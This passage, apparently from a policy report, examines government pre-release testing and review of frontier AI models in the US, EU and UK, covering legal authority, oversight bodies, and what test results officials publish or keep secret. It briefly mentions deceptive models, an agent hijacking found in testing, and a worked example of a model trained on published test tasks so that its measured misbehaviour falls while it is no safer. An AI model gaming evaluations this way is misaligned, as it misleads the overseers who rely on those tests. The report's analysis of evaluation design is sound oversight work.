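The EU does much better on the first question, at least for predictability. But De Mooy warns that computing power is only a rough screen for danger. Better methods let companies get the same ability from less computing, and a small amount of further training can change what a model does without taking it over the threshold. She would keep a public threshold and add tests of dangerous abilities, with some of the tests kept secret. American export rules worked this way for decades. The government published the length of encryption key that needed a licence but kept its methods of assessment classified.

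De Mooy wants a fixed maximum time for reviews, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This would stop a review from dragging on because no official was willing to approve the release. An awkward precedent is the old default in American drug law, which let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless officials acted. In the thalidomide case, Frances Kelsey avoided the default by finding the application incomplete each time the deadline approached. Congress abolished the default in 1962 and made companies wait for approval. A deadline for AI reviews would need at least one similar way to delay it, such as stopping the clock while a company withholds information that officials have asked for.

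Early access gets the least attention of the four, but De Mooy thinks it may matter most. In August about 100 organisations had access to models that others couldn't use, and nobody outside knew how officials or companies had picked the organisations. A bank on the list can repair its systems weeks before a rival that isn't on it. Small firms and independent researchers have little chance of negotiating access. The EU avoids this problem only because it doesn't hold models back, and would face it too if it restricted a model to selected users.

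A European company, or an American one selling in Europe, can appeal against the Commission's decisions. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply before fining it, and the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The courts can be slow, though. Intel contested a competition fine from 2009 until it won in 2024. An appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company whose model the Commission had withdrawn from the market would have to ask the court for an urgent order suspending the withdrawal.

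In the United States, the executive order creates no rights that a company can enforce. Export control law, which the government used against Anthropic, gives companies little more protection, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on court review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that a decision was unreasonable.

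### What American law would allow

Congress would probably have to pass a law if it wanted officials to approve models before release. A president cannot create a new licensing system by executive order unless an existing law provides the power. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, as one way a president might try. Courts would be sceptical, because under the "major questions" doctrine the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance. The release of frontier models would surely qualify.

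An approval law could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms and what people write with the model's help, but not the weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. This is prudent, since a court could strike down the whole system if it lacked those protections and the court found that the amendment covers weights.

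The main precedent comes from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and the government said he needed an export licence. A federal trial court treated the source code as speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999, objecting that the rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked proper safeguards. The full appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final judgment settled the question. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code that people can read, and a file of several hundred billion weights is much harder to call an expression of ideas.

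Even when speech is involved, the government can sometimes require approval in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short fixed time, to go to court itself and prove its case, and to get a quick ruling. These conditions overlap heavily with De Mooy's. A law with a 30-day limit, published criteria and a fast appeal would be fairer to companies and more likely to survive a court challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a well-designed approval system for models, but think a law classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend in court.

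They see ordinary administrative procedure as a bigger obstacle. An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them before issuing the final version, which often takes more than a year. By then companies will have released several generations of models. Congress could put the basic duties in the law and let the agency update the tests through a quicker process, but opponents would then have more reason to say the agency had escaped control.

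### Britain's missing powers

Britain has the best-regarded testers, but almost no law supports their work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons on 18 November, names ten gaps. Three directly concern AISI's work: nobody in Britain has a statutory right of access to models, nobody routinely and independently verifies companies' safety claims, and ministers have no specific power to restrict or halt a model's release. The committee also found no duty to provide safety evidence before release or to report incidents, and too little control over models that companies use internally.

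The committee praises AISI, but says that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The interruption in September had already shown that access wasn't guaranteed. Guaranteeing action may be more important, because if AISI considers a model dangerous and the company disagrees, the company's assessment prevails.

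Among other measures, the committee suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, specific rules for known risks, and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. It recognises that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still make government access to a model a condition of selling it in Britain, as the EU does in its own market. Companies might respond by launching late in Britain or not at all, especially as it is a smaller market than the EU. If Washington forbade a company to share its model, a British law would only force the company to disobey one government or the other.

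Ministers' position has moved over the year. In April, as Hansard records, they told Parliament that regulators should deal with nearly all AI where people use it. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system answers to the health regulator. This makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays but works badly for a model that might help someone attack the hospital, because the hospital cannot examine the model and the attacker won't follow the rules. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that no single body coordinates the regulators.

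That month the AI minister described the summer's incidents to MPs (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In a letter to the Commons committee two weeks later, the minister said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Andy Burnham's four principles of 30 November echo parts of the report by Byrne's committee, but they don't give AISI a right to see anything.

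The government has not formally answered the report. Governments normally do so within two months, which would mean by January 2027. The quickest route to legal powers is probably the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The committee is already examining what the bill might do about AI, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A cybersecurity law is a suitable place for rules on agents that break into computers, but an odd one for rules on biological weapons or deceptive models, so Britain would still need another law for those.

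### Should the tester also be the regulator?

If Parliament creates these powers, it will have to decide whether to give them to AISI. The EU gave its AI Office responsibility for both testing and regulation. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues instead for making AISI an independent technical body that does not regulate.

A single agency that both tests models and enforces the rules would be cheaper and would need fewer experts, who are scarce. A regulator without its own testers may also end up accepting what a company's engineers say, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX. If the testers can order a company to fix a flaw they find, they don't have to persuade a second agency that it is serious.

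However, AISI's best-documented success was its 2025 work on OpenAI's unfinished safeguards, and a regulator might not have had the relationship that made this work possible. OpenAI showed AISI's staff details that would have been very useful in a prosecution. A company that could be fined for what it revealed would be more guarded. Judging how well a model can hack is also a different task from deciding how much risk the country should accept. The Commons committee wants a government answerable to Parliament to make that decision. If scientists had to make it, they would come under pressure to adjust their findings to suit it.

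American aviation offers a workable way to separate investigation from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so people have less reason to hide things from it. The Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. It can reject the Board's recommendations, but the Transportation Department must formally reply to them within 90 days.

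Like the Board, an AI tester would need a legal right to the evidence. AISI could then demand access to a model and work with the company as it does now, while a separate regulator decided on penalties and restrictions. It would be hard to decide what AISI must tell the regulator, because companies would see AISI as an informant if it reported every flaw, but the regulator wouldn't know about serious dangers if it reported nothing. A reasonable rule would be to give the company a short time to fix a flaw, and require AISI to report any serious danger that remained after that. For a model about to go on sale, the deadline would have to fall before the release.

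## What should the public be told about the tests?

A government test can protect people who never hear about it. When CAISI showed OpenAI how an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, before the public knew about them. Publishing the findings before the fix would only have helped attackers.

People need some way to judge the testers. Without published information, they can't tell whether officials examined a model for a month or an afternoon, whether the company acted on the findings, or whether a minister held a model back for a bad reason. They also need to know the rules of a review, which officials can publish without revealing any results or how the tests work.

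### From the date of a test to its tasks

Some facts about a test are nearly harmless, and others could help someone build a weapon. The table lists them roughly from least to most sensitive.

| What officials could publish | Who gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Customers, who can tell tested models from untested ones | Reveals an unreleased model if published early; buyers may mistake it for approval |
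| Dates and length | Anyone judging how thorough the test was | Rivals may guess launch plans |
| Access given | Researchers, who can judge what a low score means | May reveal some of how a company's systems work |
| Risks covered | Legislators, who can see what nobody examined | Shows companies and attackers where testers aren't looking |
| Outcome | Customers, investors and the company's rivals | May cost a company sales over a disputed judgement, or hint at an unfixed flaw |
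| Scores | Defenders and researchers | Helps criminals choose a model |
| Tasks | Researchers who want to repeat the test | Companies can train on them; some reveal weapons secrets |

Officials could publish the first four for almost any model on the day of its release, since the company is announcing the model then anyway. A hospital would learn far more from a note that officials had tested the final version for six days, with reduced safeguards, for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, than from a company's statement that it "worked with government testers".

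Officials could announce the decision reached in a review and keep the technical reasons secret. De Mooy proposes that every American review end in one of five decisions: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length while officials gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power.

Tasks are different because publishing them can make the test's results misleading. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 40 of 100 simulated scenarios, and its developer trains it to behave well in 30 that the testers have published. If the training doesn't change how it behaves in other scenarios, it will still misbehave in about 28 of the remaining 70. Its measured rate of misbehavior falls from 40% to 28%, although it is no safer in situations the developer hadn't seen. Testers can avoid this by publishing a sample of tasks and no longer using them for scoring.

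Car safety tests have the same problem. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, took seven small SUVs that had done well in a crash test on the driver's side and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only one did well on both. The published test had still made cars safer for drivers, so it made sense to add a passenger-side test, as the institute did.

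The order of the table depends on the type of risk. For nuclear weapons, even the outcome of a test may be too sensitive to publish, because a hostile state could learn from it which model to steal. Tests of models that a company never sells are also hard to disclose, since announcing a test would reveal the project. Officials could at least include these models in an annual count without naming them.

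### What AISI publishes

AISI has become more willing to name models. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five models without identifying them, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute*. By the end of that year it had published detailed joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In 2026 it published its results on Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. It also published an account that year of the July incident in its own testing, although the account was embarrassing and no law is known to have required it.

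AISI is more guarded about weapons, and has mostly published its biology results pooled across models. It also writes confidential reports for companies, including more than a dozen for OpenAI in 2025, which outsiders know about mainly because OpenAI chose to mention them. When AISI publishes nothing about a new model, readers can't tell whether it found nothing, found something too sensitive to discuss, or never had the model. A public list of tested models would at least rule out the last possibility.

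Readers may also learn about a government's test from the company's system card. The company decides how much of the test to describe there, and can include only the reassuring results. In a letter published by Sen. Britt's office, a group of senators called such documents "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models", but the comparison is too generous because American regulators decide what a food label must list. The testers could write the system card's description of their test themselves, or at least state publicly whether they consider it fair.

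### The halt at CAISI

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, which relied on unnamed sources. At the time, concern was growing that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

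The halt did not stop all of CAISI's publishing. NIST lists several CAISI publications from the following months, including assessments of three Chinese models, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to uplift studies that is open for comment until February 2027. The assessments are detailed. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, sets out its scope, benchmarks, test settings and statistics in 21 pages. On the report's scale of general ability, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model solves half the tasks, the higher-scoring one would solve about 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

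In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish such evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate". The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna reminded the Commerce Department of this in August (Khanna (2026), in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*).

The silence therefore mainly affects American models, on which CAISI had already published little. NIST's list shows no report devoted to one since the joint test of o1 in December 2024. American models have since appeared as comparisons. For example, the assessment of Kimi K3 averages the results of the strongest American models on one set of hacking tasks, according to TechInformed. The halt ended few regular reports, but it came a month after CAISI signed agreements with three more American companies, when CAISI might have started publishing more. The Commerce Department had already removed without explanation the part of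 its website describing those agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Officials probably had aims besides keeping useful information from attackers when they decided what to publish. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so a report on its hacking skills could help a criminal more than a report on a closed model that its developer monitors. The decision may reflect CAISI's duties of confidentiality to American companies or the administration's wish to make Chinese models look bad, but the public evidence doesn't settle which.

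CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would transfer there, and that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and another White House official to co-manage the centre. If both accounts are right, Cairncross was helping to run the centre when he helped stop its reports. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

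In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and without published results, outsiders would have trouble noticing that findings had been toned down.

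### The unpublished framework

The August framework is a set of rules, so most of the reasons for hiding test results do not apply to it. The companies have seen it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, Fortune (2026) reports, citing Politico. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the meeting on 4 August. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the document private. Officials had told companies they would hold a public event to promote it.

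Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner wrote to the administration that day (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). They asked, among other things, what process and standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (Sen. Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). That format would have let officials protect real secrets without withholding everything else.

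In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked Trump to release the framework (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still secret on 6 October, when Democrats pressed the White House again.

In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the review. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which can force a quicker answer than an ordinary lawsuit.

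The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in early November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early December there was no public sign that the office had reversed that decision.

The Act lets agencies withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information, but neither exemption obviously covers the whole framework. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process, not the framework. As Axios points out, it just doesn't require officials to publish the framework. Officials have also described the framework to a group of companies, which suggests that much of it isn't classified. It should contain few trade secrets, because officials wrote its rules.

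The government could argue instead that the document records internal deliberations. The Supreme Court decided in 1975 that the exemption for deliberations does not protect an agency's "working law", the rules it actually applies. Officials might reply that a voluntary framework isn't law. A judge might then have to examine how voluntary it is, which the administration may prefer to avoid.

### What secrecy protects

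Some secrecy is justified. A test of whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon needs questions about the details that matter. Publishing those questions would tell readers which details to look for, and reporting which ones the model got right would be worse.

The details of an unfixed flaw also need to be kept secret, but usually only for a limited time. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar deadline could work for flaws in an AI model's filters, but not for a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model after its release.

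Once a model is on sale, trade secrets are a poor reason to hide how long it was tested, though they do justify withholding how the company trained it and, before launch, the fact that it exists.

The hardest argument to assess is that companies will stop cooperating if testers publish too much. Where access is voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model, and the public would then lose the fixes made privately as well as the report. AISI says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". That explanation is flattering to AISI, but it has kept receiving models after publishing unwelcome results about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so companies evidently tolerate some openness. It is unknown how much more they would tolerate.

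Bank examiners have an extra reason to keep their findings private, because a bad report can cause a run that destroys a sound bank in days. An AI company might lose customers over a bad report, but it has no depositors who can all demand their money back at once.

### What secrecy costs

The halt came three days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A one-page summary from CAISI, without attack details, could have let the public check Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable's safeguards.

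Secrecy also makes mistakes in the tests harder to catch. AISI reported how many attempts Mythos Preview had on its simulated networks and that nobody was defending them. Outsiders could therefore see how little ten attempts prove and debate what the results meant for real companies. Nobody outside government can check a classified benchmark in this way. If the NSA's agent software is poor or its tasks are too easy, the error may go unnoticed until a dangerous model passes or a harmless one is delayed.

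In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but similarly asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help the researchers and companies who build the next tests (Sen. Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). He also credited CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek with helping businesses avoid unsafe models. The same reasoning applies to a business choosing between two American models.

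The claim that openness builds public trust has less direct evidence. Honest reports will sometimes make people trust AI less, as they should when the results are bad. But if the rulebook is secret, people have to trust both the officials and the companies. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Nolan quotes, objects that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." This is slightly too strong, since companies could follow secret rules that made their models safer, though nobody else could tell whether they had.

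### Telling people more without telling them everything

De Mooy's fifth question about the American review is what the public will be told, and when. At a minimum, she wants annual unclassified statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. Congress would get an unclassified summary, and the public would get prompt notice, with a stated reason, whenever a review led to a restriction. She would let officials classify particular technical findings, but not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

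Annual statistics would show whether reviews were getting longer, but they would be of little use to anyone choosing a model. A decision made in January might not appear until the next January, after several newer models had replaced the one reviewed. Readers could also sometimes work out which company an anonymous figure referred to, because there are so few frontier companies. This would do little harm, since most of the companies' models would be public by then.

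A rule requiring prompt public notice would do more. In June the government sent its letter to Anthropic privately, and the public learned about it when Anthropic had to switch off its models. But the rule would not have covered OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, because officials could say that they had only made a request and that OpenAI had agreed. The rule should therefore cover requests to delay or limit a release, including those that companies accept.

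De Mooy also wants consequences for officials who fail to report. They would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can examine an agency's records. Exceptions would go in a public log. If the failures continued, the review would expire unless Congress renewed it.

Inspectors general can read classified files, so they are well suited to checking the NSA's part of the review. The NSA, the Commerce Department and the Treasury each have an inspector general, but the White House does not, so moving CAISI's senior staff there could put some of their work outside any inspector general's oversight. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

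The government could also give a few outside scientists security clearances and let them read everything. They could then publish a short opinion on whether the tests were sound and whether the public summary was fair. They would need fixed terms and no financial ties to the companies, and officials should not choose all of them. Such people would be hard to find, since most experts on frontier models work for the companies, receive access from them, or might want a job there.

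The Pentagon has published results from secret testing for decades. Congress created an office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of new weapons, and the office publishes a version of its annual report to Congress. The public version describes faults in named weapons, such as the F-35 fighter, and leaves out details an enemy could use. An AI tester could report on models in the same way. But the office depends on the department it criticises, and in 2025 the defence secretary cut its staff by about half.

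In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, already reads secret material from the intelligence agencies and publishes reports with the sensitive parts removed. Ministers could let it read AISI's confidential reports too. Its members would then know when a company had released a model against AISI's advice, even if they couldn't tell the public why AISI had objected.
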